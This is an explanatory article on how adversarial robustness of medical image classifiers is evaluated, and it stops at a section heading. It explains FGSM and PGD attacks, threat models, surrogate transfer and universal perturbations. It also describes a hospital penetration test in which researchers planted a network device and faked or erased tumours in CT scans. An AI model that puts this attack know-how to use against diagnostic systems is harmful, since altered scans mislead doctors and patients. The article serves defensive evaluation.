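# Adversarial robustness evaluation of medical image classifiers: common pitfalls and recommended practice

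## What a robustness evaluation measures

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns scores for the diseases it may show. An adversarial robustness evaluation tests how often the classifier still gives the right answer after someone has deliberately altered the scan to make it fail. An altered scan that makes the classifier err, while the correct answer stays the same, is called an adversarial example. The change is usually too faint for a doctor to notice.

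Much of this research uses chest X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence for Pulmonary Abnormality Detection in Chest X-Ray Imaging* (2026), a review, describes them as the most widely used imaging method for lung and heart disease, and one on which human readers often disagree. Researchers have attacked chest X-ray classifiers since 2018. Several studies report attacks that succeed on all or nearly all images, while others find that models keep a fair share of their correct answers. Much of this variation comes from what each study attacked and what it counted as a failure.

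### From a radiograph to a set of scores

A computer represents a greyscale radiograph as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of weighted sums and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the scores disagree with the correct label.

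Photograph classifiers and chest X-ray classifiers usually part ways after the logits. A photograph classifier has to pick one answer (dog, cat, truck), so it puts the logits z through a function called softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In a single-label classifier, the class scores sum to 1 and the model predicts the class with the highest score. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu et al., 2019) used this kind of classifier for medical images. But a patient can have several things wrong at once, so most large chest X-ray models are multi-label classifiers. They apply a sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to each logit z, which gives each finding a separate score between 0 and 1.

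Suppose the logits are 2 for fluid around the lung, 1 for a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) and −2 for a nodule. Softmax turns them into 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the predicted class is fluid. Separate sigmoids turn the same logits into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.12. Each sigmoid score depends only on its own logit, so the model can report both fluid and collapse.

How robust a classifier looks depends partly on the thresholds that turn its sigmoid scores into yes-or-no predictions, and each finding needs its own threshold. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used a classifier for 15 diseases. They used a separate set of images to choose a threshold for each disease that maximised the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Rare findings seldom get high scores, and their thresholds are often well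 below 0.5. If the threshold for a nodule were 0.10, the score of 0.12 above would count as "present", and an attacker would need to lower it by only a little over 0.02 to change the prediction to "absent".

The findings are not independent of one another either. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, point out that one radiograph can show several diseases at once. In the labels of one large collection, they found that infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) and atelectasis often appear together, while infiltration and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) rarely do. An attack on a multi-label model can erase a finding, add one, or do both, rather than only swapping one answer for another as in a photograph classifier. It can also produce combinations of findings that a radiologist would almost never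 see.

### Searching for the worst image

An evaluation has to fix how much the attacker may change. The usual rule is a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the change to each pixel. In an ordinary 8-bit image, which has 256 grey levels, ε = 1/255 allows every pixel to move up or down by one level. Attackers then look for the permitted change δ that does the most damage:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

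Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Researchers call the permitted region an ε-ball, although under this measure it is a box centred on the original image. The loss-maximising image in the box is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and the correct diagnosis has not changed.

Attacks maximize the loss as a proxy for wrong answers, because a count of wrong answers has no useful gradient to follow. In a binary classifier, this substitution does no harm, because if the model misclassifies any image the attack is allowed to produce, it also misclassifies the one with the highest loss. In a multi-label model, the loss is normally a sum over all the findings, so this guarantee no longer holds. An attack can increase the sum by making the prediction for one finding extremely wrong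 while the others stay on the correct side of their thresholds.

Nobody can normally compute the true maximum for a large network, so an attack is only an attempt to get near it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, noted that one can never be certain a given attack has found the worst example. A failed attack therefore does not show that the model is safe on that image. A robustness figure obtained from attacks is an upper limit on the real one, and a better attack can only lower it.

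The simplest attempt takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the direction. It changes every pixel by the full ε, brightening the pixel if that raises the loss and darkening it if brightening would lower the loss.

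A model with three input pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the logit is z = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ − 1, the image is (0.60, 0.40, 0.50), and the finding is present.

1. The logit is 1.8 − 1.6 + 1.0 − 1 = 0.2. The sigmoid gives 0.55, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so the model correctly reports the finding.
2. The loss is −log(0.55), or 0.60. Its gradient is −0.45 times the weights, which comes to (−1.35, 1.80, −0.90). The signs are (−1, +1, −1).
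3. With ε = 0.05, the new image is (0.55, 0.45, 0.45).
4. The new logit is 1.65 − 1.80 + 0.90 − 1 = −0.25. The score drops to 0.44, the loss rises to 0.83, and the model reports the finding as absent.

The logit fell by 0.45, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.05 × 9). No change within the budget could have lowered it further, and Goodfellow and colleagues observe that FGSM is exact for models of this kind. Random signs would have worked less well, because only two of the eight ways to move all three pixels by 0.05 flip the answer.

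The more pixels an image has, the larger the effect of a chosen change compared with a random one. In a linear model, a chosen change can shift the logit by ε times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, weights with a size of only 0.01, and a budget of one grey level, the 50,176 small changes add up to a shift of about 2, enough to take a score from 0.73 to 0.28. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and the typical shift is around 0.009. A test with random noise is therefore very weak evidence of robustness to an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to behave the same way. Their clearest demonstration used a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, a far larger budget than medical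 studies normally allow.

Deep networks do bend, though, and the best direction at the original image may be a poor one a little further along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel that has left the box back to its edge. An implementation also has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. With α = 0.02, the first pixel in the example above would go from 0.60 to 0.58, then 0.56, then 0.54, and the projection would return it to 0.55, the lowest value within the budget. PGD reaches exactly the same point as FGSM on a linear model, but usually finds a higher loss on a deep network. Ma and colleagues describe the common version, which starts from a random point in the box instead of the image itself.

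PGD's reputation rests largely on an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD on five images from two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, using 100,000 random starting points for each image. The runs ended at many different images, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find examples with much higher loss. Their evidence included no radiographs. The conjecture also depends on the attack taking enough steps and the gradients carrying useful information, and either condition can fail.

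The main defence, adversarial training, is also built around this search. Mądry and colleagues run the maximisation during training, so that the network learns from the worst images PGD can find against its current weights.

### Turning attacks into a number

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack causes it to misclassify 630 of those, robust accuracy is 27% and the attack success rate is 70%. Ghamizi and colleagues instead define success rate as 1 minus robust accuracy, which gives 73% here. The two definitions would differ more if the model had classified only 600 images correctly before the attack and the same 270 had survived, giving success rates of 55% and 73%.

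AUROC is the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it. It needs no threshold, and multi-label studies often compute it for each finding and then average. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Under attack it can fall below 0.5, meaning that images without the finding score higher than images with it more often than not. Pal and colleagues lowered the AUROC of several multi-disease classifiers to between 0.44 and 0.49.

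These figures are all hard to interpret without the accuracy on unaltered images and the proportion of test cases in each class. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a well-known set of 5,856 chest X-rays of children, with 390 pneumonia cases and 234 normal ones in the test set. A classifier that labelled every image "pneumonia" would have a robust accuracy of 62.5% on that test set, against any attack at any budget, but an AUROC of only 0.5.

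### The image collections

Five public collections of chest X-rays recur in this literature.

| Collection | Images (approx.) | Origin | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,000 | US National Institutes of Health | A text-mining program run on radiology reports |
| CheXpert | 224,000 | Stanford | A different program run on reports, with "uncertain" as a possible label |
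| PadChest | 160,000 | A hospital in Alicante, Spain | Reports, of which physicians labelled 27% by hand and a trained model the rest |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | A hospital in Boston | Programs run on reports |
| RSNA Pneumonia | 30,000 | A selection from the NIH images | Radiologists, who marked areas suggesting pneumonia |

In most of these datasets, a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and no one checked them against the images. RSNA has better labels but no patients who aren't already in NIH, so testing an NIH-trained model on RSNA does not show how it performs at another hospital.

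*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes the second version of MedMNIST as a large but lightweight benchmark of two- and three-dimensional biomedical images. It gathers 18 datasets, from skin photographs to CT scans, in a standard size that was originally only 28 by 28 pixels. Experiments on it take little compute, which explains its popularity. Two of its datasets are shrunken copies of the NIH collection and the children's pneumonia set, so a result on "MedMNIST" may come from familiar radiographs with most of the detail gone. A 224-by-224 image has 64 times as many pixels for an attacker to change, and there is no good reason to expect a robustness figure measured at one size to hold at the other.

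### Why published results conflict

Ghamizi and colleagues compiled the best inventory of how researchers have tested chest X-ray classifiers. They started from two earlier surveys and collected the 16 peer-reviewed studies published from 2018 to 2021.

| Design choice | Studies (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Used a single chest X-ray dataset | 16 |
| Tested only yes-or-no classification | 9 |
| Tested a single network architecture | 9 |
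| Considered an attacker with less than white-box access | 5 |
| Tested a strong defence | 2 |
| Tested only a weak or already broken defence | 5 |

Each study used only one dataset, and the dataset varied between studies. Five are listed as using NIH images, five COVID-19 collections, four pneumonia sets, one RSNA and one a custom set. If one group reports a fragile model on NIH images and another reports a sturdier one on COVID-19 scans, the difference could come from the network, the patients, the labels or the difficulty of the task, and neither study includes the comparison needed to identify the cause. Where a study tested a single architecture, it is also unclear whether the result applies to chest X-rays in general or only to that network.

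Ghamizi and colleagues argue that testing on yes-or-no classification makes models look more robust than they are, because multi-label classifiers are much easier to attack. They have less evidence for this than for their other criticisms. They cite experiments by Ma and colleagues in which PGD succeeded more than 99% of the time against two-, three- and four-class models, and did slightly worse as the number of classes grew. This does not directly contradict their claim, because those models gave only one answer per image, and adding a class to a softmax is not the same as adding a separate sigmoid score. How easy an attack is also depends on its goal. An attacker who needs to flip any one of 18 findings has 18 chances. Pal and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when every disease truly present was predicted absent, which is much harder for a patient with three diseases. The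 claim by Ghamizi and colleagues is plausible when flipping any one finding is enough, but unproven when the attacker must hide every disease.

Eleven of the 16 studies considered only a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and gradients. Testing against this attacker is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but it poorly predicts what an outsider could do to a hospital's system.

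The row on defences probably matters most for interpreting the alarming numbers. Adding up the last two rows leaves nine studies that tested no defence. The 100% success rates in the early studies come from undefended models. They are good evidence that ordinary training gives little protection against a white-box attacker, but they reveal almost nothing about how well a defended chest X-ray classifier could resist one.

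The attacks varied as well. Fourteen studies used PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack, both potentially strong methods, but according to Ghamizi and colleagues they ran them for very few steps and on small budgets. The studies also reported different metrics: ten reported accuracy, three reported success rate without accuracy, one reported only AUROC, and one reported only the loss. The listing shows no metric for the remaining study.

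All of these counts are several years old, and no later review appears to have repeated them for chest X-rays. The closest is *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which covers every type of medical image and tasks beyond classification. Dong and colleagues find that most attack studies still assume white-box access, and that the field lacks a unified and fair way to compare defences. They list about 70 defence papers with the attacks each defence was tested against. Only five entries include "AA", apparently AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that has been a standard minimum test since 2020. AutoAttack was not designed for some of the tasks in these papers, so the proportion among papers where it applies is somewhat higher, but still low.

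Papers from 2026 suggest that practice has improved in places but is still not uniform. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) finds that medical evaluations still rely largely on the success rate alone. Two other papers both use MedMNIST but with different attacks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tests its models on five of the datasets with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tests on seven, with FGSM and a short run of PGD, and averages the results over attack strengths. The paper rightly warns that this is not a comprehensive assessment. Because the attacks differ, a comparison of the two papers' results would reflect the attacks at least as much as the models.

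In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in robustness testing generally: mismatched models, unverified attack code, and unequal amounts of computation. They built a benchmark, AttackBench, that runs existing implementations of gradient attacks under identical conditions and ranks them by how close each comes to the best result.

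## The threat model: who could alter the image, and with what knowledge

An attacker has to reach an image before altering it. This is easy in a laboratory test, because the researcher has the image, the label and the model. In a hospital, the image passes through several computers run by different people, few of whom have access to the model's weights. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and may change. Two studies of the same attack on the same classifier can lead to opposite conclusions if the attacker has the weights in only one.

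### From the scanner to the model

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used published descriptions, commercial systems and their own surveys of hospitals to map the route a scan usually takes. A control computer next to the scanner, typically a Windows PC, saves each scan as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, which stores the pixels together with details of the scan. The computer sends the file to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a central server from which radiologists fetch scans to read. Classifier software also needs a copy, which it converts to the model's input range and shrinks, often to 224 or 256 pixels a side.

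| Where | Who could change the image | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the camera or sensor | Staff who take the picture | A physical object, such as a patterned sticker on the lens |
| Scanner's control computer | A technician, a real or fake service engineer, an intruder | A login, a software flaw or a fraudulent update |
| Cable between scanner and PACS | Anyone who gets into the room | A small device, and traffic without working encryption |
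| PACS server | An administrator, or an intruder from the hospital network or the internet | Credentials or a software flaw |
| Radiologist's computer | The radiologist, or malware | Access to that machine, which reaches only the scans opened there |
| Preprocessing and AI server | IT staff, the AI vendor, an intruder | Access to the server |
| Copy sent to another clinic or an insurer | Whoever sends or receives it | The file and ordinary software |

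Who sees the altered image depends on where the attacker changes it. If the change happens before the file reaches the PACS, the radiologist and the model both receive the altered image, so the change must not look suspicious to the radiologist. If it happens on the AI server, the radiologist still sees the original, and the attacker has little reason to make the change subtle. But anyone who controls that server could probably rewrite the model's output directly. Adversarial examples make most sense for someone who can alter the image but not the model's output, such as a clinic that sends scans to an insurer's software.

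Most evaluations alter the image after preprocessing, where an attack works most easily. An attacker who alters the full-size file must also account for shrinking when calculating the alteration, because shrinking a radiograph of 2,000 by 3,000 pixels blends neighbouring pixels and can wash out a fine pattern. This requires knowing or guessing how the software shrinks the image.

Digital signatures would close several of these routes. DICOM lets a scanner sign each file, and any later change to the pixels, however faint, would invalidate the signature. Some PACS vendors offer the feature, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital use it. A signature would not detect changes made before signing, such as those caused by a sticker on the lens.

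### A break-in at a hospital

The best evidence on access comes from a penetration test, a break-in the hospital had agreed to. Mirsky and colleagues waited at night until cleaners opened the doors of the radiology department. They connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, between a CT scanner's control computer and the PACS network, and hid it under a floor panel. Installing it took 30 seconds. They could control the device by Wi-Fi from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

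To check that they could intercept scans, the researchers scanned a medical dummy. The system sent the scan over the network twice, once in plain text and once over a connection that should have used encryption but left the contents readable. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff. The PACS supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

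The test covered one hospital several years ago, and that hospital may have been unusually careless. Still, the supplier's answer suggests that the missing encryption was widespread. The test also shows that an intruder could alter every scan from a machine without knowing anything about the hospital's AI software.

To show what such an intruder could do, Mirsky and colleagues trained two generative networks to fill in a blanked-out cube of a lung CT scan, one with a large nodule that looks like cancer and the other with tissue that looks free of it. Three radiologists then read 80 scans without knowing that 60 were fake. They reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with injected nodules (30 scans, three readers). They missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of scans from which real cancers had been removed, but the paper's headline success rate for removal is 95.8%. An AI screening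 model that had won a $1 million competition classified all 30 injected scans as cancerous and 26 of the 30 removal scans as cancer-free, although the paper describes the AI as completely fooled.

Once the radiologists knew about the attack, injections still succeeded 70% of the time and removals 90%.

These scans are not adversarial examples, because the visible evidence of disease changes and a competent doctor reading the altered scan would give a different diagnosis. They still matter here because an attacker who can edit files and wants a false diagnosis may find it easier to paint in a tumour than to compute a perturbation for a model they have never seen. Painting in a tumour requires no knowledge of the model, and it also fools the doctor.

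Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, consider adversarial perturbations a likelier threat than synthetic anatomy, because it is hard to guarantee that synthetic anatomy looks realistic, while a small enough perturbation doesn't visibly change the image. The CT-GAN results weaken that argument, at least for lung nodules. CT-GAN was trained on 888 public scans, and each network took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

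### The fields of a threat model

A usable threat model has to fill in at least five fields.

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Goal | Hide a disease, invent one, or cause any error at all |
| Knowledge | Which of these the attacker has: weights, architecture, starting weights, training data, preprocessing, any defence |
| Access | Where on the route the attacker can change the image, and who sees it afterwards |
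| Queries | How many images the attacker may submit to the model, and whether scores or only decisions come back |
| Permitted change | What kind of alteration, and how large |

Researchers call an attack targeted if it aims at a particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. In a yes-or-no classifier, each image has only one wrong answer, so the two are the same, but the choice of images still matters. An attacker who only wants to hide disease would not alter healthy scans, so an average over all test images includes attacks this person would not make.

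The attacker's knowledge determines whether an attack is called white-box, grey-box or black-box. A grey-box attack uses partial knowledge, such as the architecture or the training data, without white-box access. A black-box attack uses neither the weights nor the training data. It works either by querying the target model or by transfer, in which the attacker computes the altered image on a substitute model (the surrogate) and uses it on the target. Medical papers often call any attack that doesn't use the weights "black-box", even if the surrogate was trained on the same images as the target. Under the definitions here, an attack with such a surrogate is grey-box.

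Bortsova and colleagues state their threat model explicitly, and they knew of no earlier robustness study of medical systems that did. Their attacker wants any misclassification, can alter only the input and only after training, must keep the change subtle or invisible, and may not query the target. The attacker never has the weights, and the experiments vary what else the attacker lacks. They also state that the altered image goes straight into the network, so their threat model leaves out the preprocessing problem.

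### Billing fraud and drug approval

The argument that someone would want to alter a medical image comes mainly from Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built three yes-or-no classifiers, for diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer (from photographs of the retina), pneumothorax (from NIH chest X-rays) and melanoma (from close-up photographs of the skin). Each was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, trained first on the everyday photographs in ImageNet and then on the medical images.

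They ran PGD for 20 steps with ε = 0.02, first on the target model and then on an independently trained ResNet-50, and transferred the images altered using the ResNet-50 to the target. They also made adversarial patches, which are visible patterned squares optimised over many images, positions and rotations so that adding one to almost any image pushes the model's prediction towards the attacker's chosen class. As a control, they pasted in patches cut from ordinary images that the model had classified with the most confidence. The table gives accuracy, with AUROC in brackets.

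| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
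| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |

The control rules out the possibility that adversarial patches work by covering up the disease, because ordinary patches cover just as much and reduce accuracy far less. Ordinary patches do lower the chest X-ray AUROC to 0.539 while accuracy stays at 92.1%, which would happen if images without pneumothorax greatly outnumbered those with it.

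The transferred results look almost as bad as the white-box ones, and Finlayson and colleagues conclude that attacks are likely to be feasible whether or not the attacker has direct access to the model. But their surrogate had the same architecture as the target, and Bortsova and colleagues list the study among those that used the same training data for both, so the attacker in this test knew almost everything about the target except its final weights.

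The argument about motive starts with the money in American healthcare, which cost about $3.3 trillion in 2016. One estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Payment depends on diagnostic codes, and some providers already choose codes to raise the bill. Insurers want proof of the diagnosis and will at some point ask for an algorithm to confirm it. The provider seeking payment also takes the image, and so has both a motive to alter it and access to it.

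Their main example is a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer could try to prevent such fraud by running every skin photograph through a melanoma classifier, but the dermatologist could add adversarial noise to the photographs. If he altered only borderline cases, where specialists already disagree, a human reviewer could hardly prove fraud.

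More money is at stake in drug trials. The median cancer drug earned $1.67 billion within four years of approval, according to a study that Finlayson and colleagues cite. Regulators increasingly accept imaging measurements as evidence that a drug works. If software measured the tumours, a company could shift the measurements slightly and still publish the scans. If insurers had to pay for eye surgery whenever an algorithm confirmed retinopathy, they too could add noise to mildly positive images so that they paid for fewer operations.

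Submitting someone else's scan would be simpler for a fraudster than altering the patient's own. But Finlayson and colleagues argue that software could catch the swap by comparing the new image with the patient's earlier ones, because retinas, chests and skin are nearly as individual as fingerprints. An adversarial example would pass that check because it is still an image of the right patient.

This account of who would gain is convincing, but its central step, payment based on an algorithm's output without close review by a doctor, was still a forecast in 2018. The account also describes an insider with easy access to images but no obvious access to the model's weights, which supports testing transfer attacks more than white-box attacks.

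### What the surrogate shares with the target

When two models have similar boundaries between "disease" and "no disease", a change that moves an image across one model's boundary tends to move it across the other's, so the attack transfers. Anything that makes two models more alike should therefore help the attacker, and Bortsova and colleagues tested this directly.

They used retinal photographs, NIH chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, and trained two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. They split each training set by patient into two equal halves so that they could train the target and surrogate on the same half or on different halves. Some models started from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. The attacks were FGSM and 20-step PGD, with ε = 0.02 for pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, equivalent to 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale. The table shows the target's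 AUROC, averaged over both attacks and both architectures.

| Target's starting weights | Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet start, same architecture, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet start, other architecture, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
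| Random | Random start, same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | Random start, same architecture, other data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Random | Random start, other architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | Random start, other architecture, other data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

On the retinal images, an attack built on a near-copy of the target completely reverses the target's ranking of the images, as it did in the study by Finlayson and colleagues, which used the same collection. An attack built on a surrogate with a different architecture, trained on different patients, lowers a randomly initialized target's score from 0.86 to 0.66. That loss is still serious, but it is much smaller than a complete reversal.

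Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels of each perturbation to check that the attack, rather than added noise in general, caused the drop in performance. With the shuffled perturbations at this budget, the chest X-ray AUROC was 0.75.

Pretraining made attacks transfer better where it also improved the model, raising clean AUROC by 0.08 on retinal images and 0.03 on chest X-rays. On lymph node images, it did not improve the model, and attacks between pretrained models transferred worse. This is probably because models that gain more from ImageNet keep more of what they learned there, and so resemble one another more. Identical starting weights would also tend to make two models alike, but this cannot fully explain the result, because pretraining helped the attacker even between different architectures.

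An attack built on a surrogate model is also weaker if the attacker guesses the target's initialization wrong. When the chest X-ray target started from ImageNet weights and the surrogate from random weights, AUROC fell only to 0.55 instead of 0.31, even though both models had the same architecture and data.

Bortsova and colleagues conclude that systems trained on private data are less exposed, but their last experiment shows that this doesn't always hold. They split the data in half, then trained the targets on a tenth of one half and the surrogates on all of the other. The attacks had little effect on randomly initialized targets, though those models performed poorly to begin with. The pretrained retina model's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 under attack from a surrogate that had the same architecture but was trained on entirely different patients. Keeping the images private gave that model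 very little protection, presumably because the attacker could download the same ImageNet weights. For chest X-rays, the AUROC fell much less, from 0.69 to 0.58.

The "different" data in these experiments came from the same collection, with the same scanners and labelling method. A real outsider's images would differ more, so the attack would probably transfer less well. But FGSM and short PGD were not designed for transfer, and stronger methods exist. The figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on transfer, but they show that "black-box accuracy" means little unless the study reports what the surrogate shared with the target.

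Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to keep architectures, starting weights and details of the training data confidential, and to consider avoiding standard components. They recommend this only as a supplement to real defences. Keeping these details confidential also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a product is any good.

### One pattern for many images

PGD computes a new perturbation for each image, and an intruder with a small device on a network cable may not have the time or the model to do that. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is a single pattern, prepared in advance, that the attacker adds to every image.

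Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, built such patterns for skin photographs, cross-sectional retinal scans (OCT) and children's chest X-rays. Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through the training images one at a time. For each image, it adds a small FGSM step to the pattern and keeps the total within a size limit. They measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. Unlike attack success rate, it also counts images that the model had already misclassified.

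Against Inception-v3, the pattern changed 92% of predictions on skin images, 70% on OCT and 82% on chest X-rays. Random patterns of the same size changed 14%, 1% and 2%. The size limit was 4% of the average image's magnitude for skin and chest, and 6% for OCT. Per pixel, 4% is about 10 of 255 grey levels (ε = 0.04), which is a generous limit for the attacker, though Hirano and colleagues describe the result as almost imperceptible. Patterns half that size could also push chest X-ray predictions toward a chosen class. One led the model to classify 96% of the test images as normal, and another led it to classify 93% as pneumonia. Without an attack, the model assigned about half the images to each class.

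Patterns made on Inception-v3 transferred poorly to other architectures, changing on average about 45% of their predictions on skin images, 2% on OCT and 10% on chest X-rays. The attacker therefore needs the model, or something very close to it, to build the pattern, but not on the day of the attack. Patient images may be easier to do without. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, found that everyday photographs can be used to build universal perturbations against medical models pretrained on such photographs.

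Hirano and colleagues also retrained their models on images with such patterns added. After five rounds, a newly made pattern fooled the OCT model 13% of the time, down from 70%. On chest X-rays the rate fell from 82% to 47%, but this is little evidence of robustness, because the model called most altered images normal and half the test images were normal.

### Is a white-box attacker realistic?

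Vendors normally keep the weights of commercial models to themselves, and the parties with the strongest motives to alter an image (clinics, trial sponsors, insurers) have no reason to hold them. An attacker skilled enough to steal the weights could probably change the model's output or the report as well. Bortsova and colleagues consider the black-box setting the most realistic for medical systems, and suggest that a company testing its own product may want to focus on the most likely attackers.

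A white-box test aims to find the most damaging image possible within a given budget. Guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019, which Bortsova and colleagues summarise, recommend testing against the most knowledgeable attacker one can imagine. A less informed attacker can do no more damage than the worst image within the same budget, so if a model classifies that image correctly, it does not matter who has the weights. A model's details are also hard to keep secret for years, because employees leave, companies publish details to win approval, and many products start from weights that anyone can download.

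This reply is correct, with two conditions that papers often leave out. The attack must be strong enough to find an image close to the worst case, and the bound applies only to the kind of change that was tested. A model that withstands every perturbation of one grey level may still fail when an attacker adds a patch or paints in a tumour.

So the two sides are mostly arguing about different claims, and the value of a test depends on whether the attack succeeded.

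| Test | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | A harmful change of this size exists | Less informed attackers would probably fail too, provided the attack was strong |
| Transfer from a similar surrogate (grey-box) | Hiding the weights is not enough | Weak evidence of safety, because a better attack may transfer |
| Transfer from a surrogate with other data and another architecture (black-box) | An outsider could succeed with little knowledge | This attack fails from this surrogate, and no more |
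| Queries | Anyone who can submit images and see the answers could succeed | The model resists this method for this many queries |
| Universal perturbation | One stored pattern harms many patients' results | Attacks made for each image may still work |
| Penetration test | An intruder could alter images at this hospital | This team did not get in by this route |

The undefended models that Finlayson and colleagues attacked failed the white-box test completely, so a hospital using them would have to rely on locked doors, encryption and secrecy.

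None of these tests measures how likely an attack is, and there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone using an adversarial example against a classifier in clinical use. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful one would look like an ordinary misreading, and few hospitals would have kept an unaltered copy of the image for comparison. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), says that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments. He also says that such attacks have grown exponentially since 2000, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of data. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in American healthcare in 2025. These figures are evidence that intruders get into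 hospital systems, but not that they alter images.

Professional guidance treats AI mainly as another piece of software to secure. *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current cybersecurity guidelines of SIIM and the American College of Radiology (ACR). Four of its authors presented them at SIIM's 2026 meeting. According to Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity guidance*, they warn that AI and cloud storage can add vulnerabilities, and recommend encryption, checks on vendors' compliance and monitoring for "adversarial threats". *Mitigating Cyber Risk* (Hardner, 2026) reports a further warning that outside AI services may become a single point of failure.

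ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) announced that the ACR's council had approved a separate document on AI, its first practice parameter for imaging AI. Under the parameter, radiology practices should test a model on local data before relying on it, and IT staff may be responsible for getting images to the model correctly and securely. Its security clause says practices should follow their own organisation's requirements for AI, so each hospital decides whether to require a check for altered images.

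## The permitted change: perturbation budgets, image formats and clinical plausibility

The last part of a threat model is the permitted change, which most studies specify with a single number. Researchers usually use ε = 8/255, or eight grey levels, to test classifiers of small photographs (32 × 32 pixels). This number has no fixed meaning in medicine because it is a fraction of the model's input range, and what that range represents differs between kinds of scan and often between studies.

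### What a budget is worth in real units

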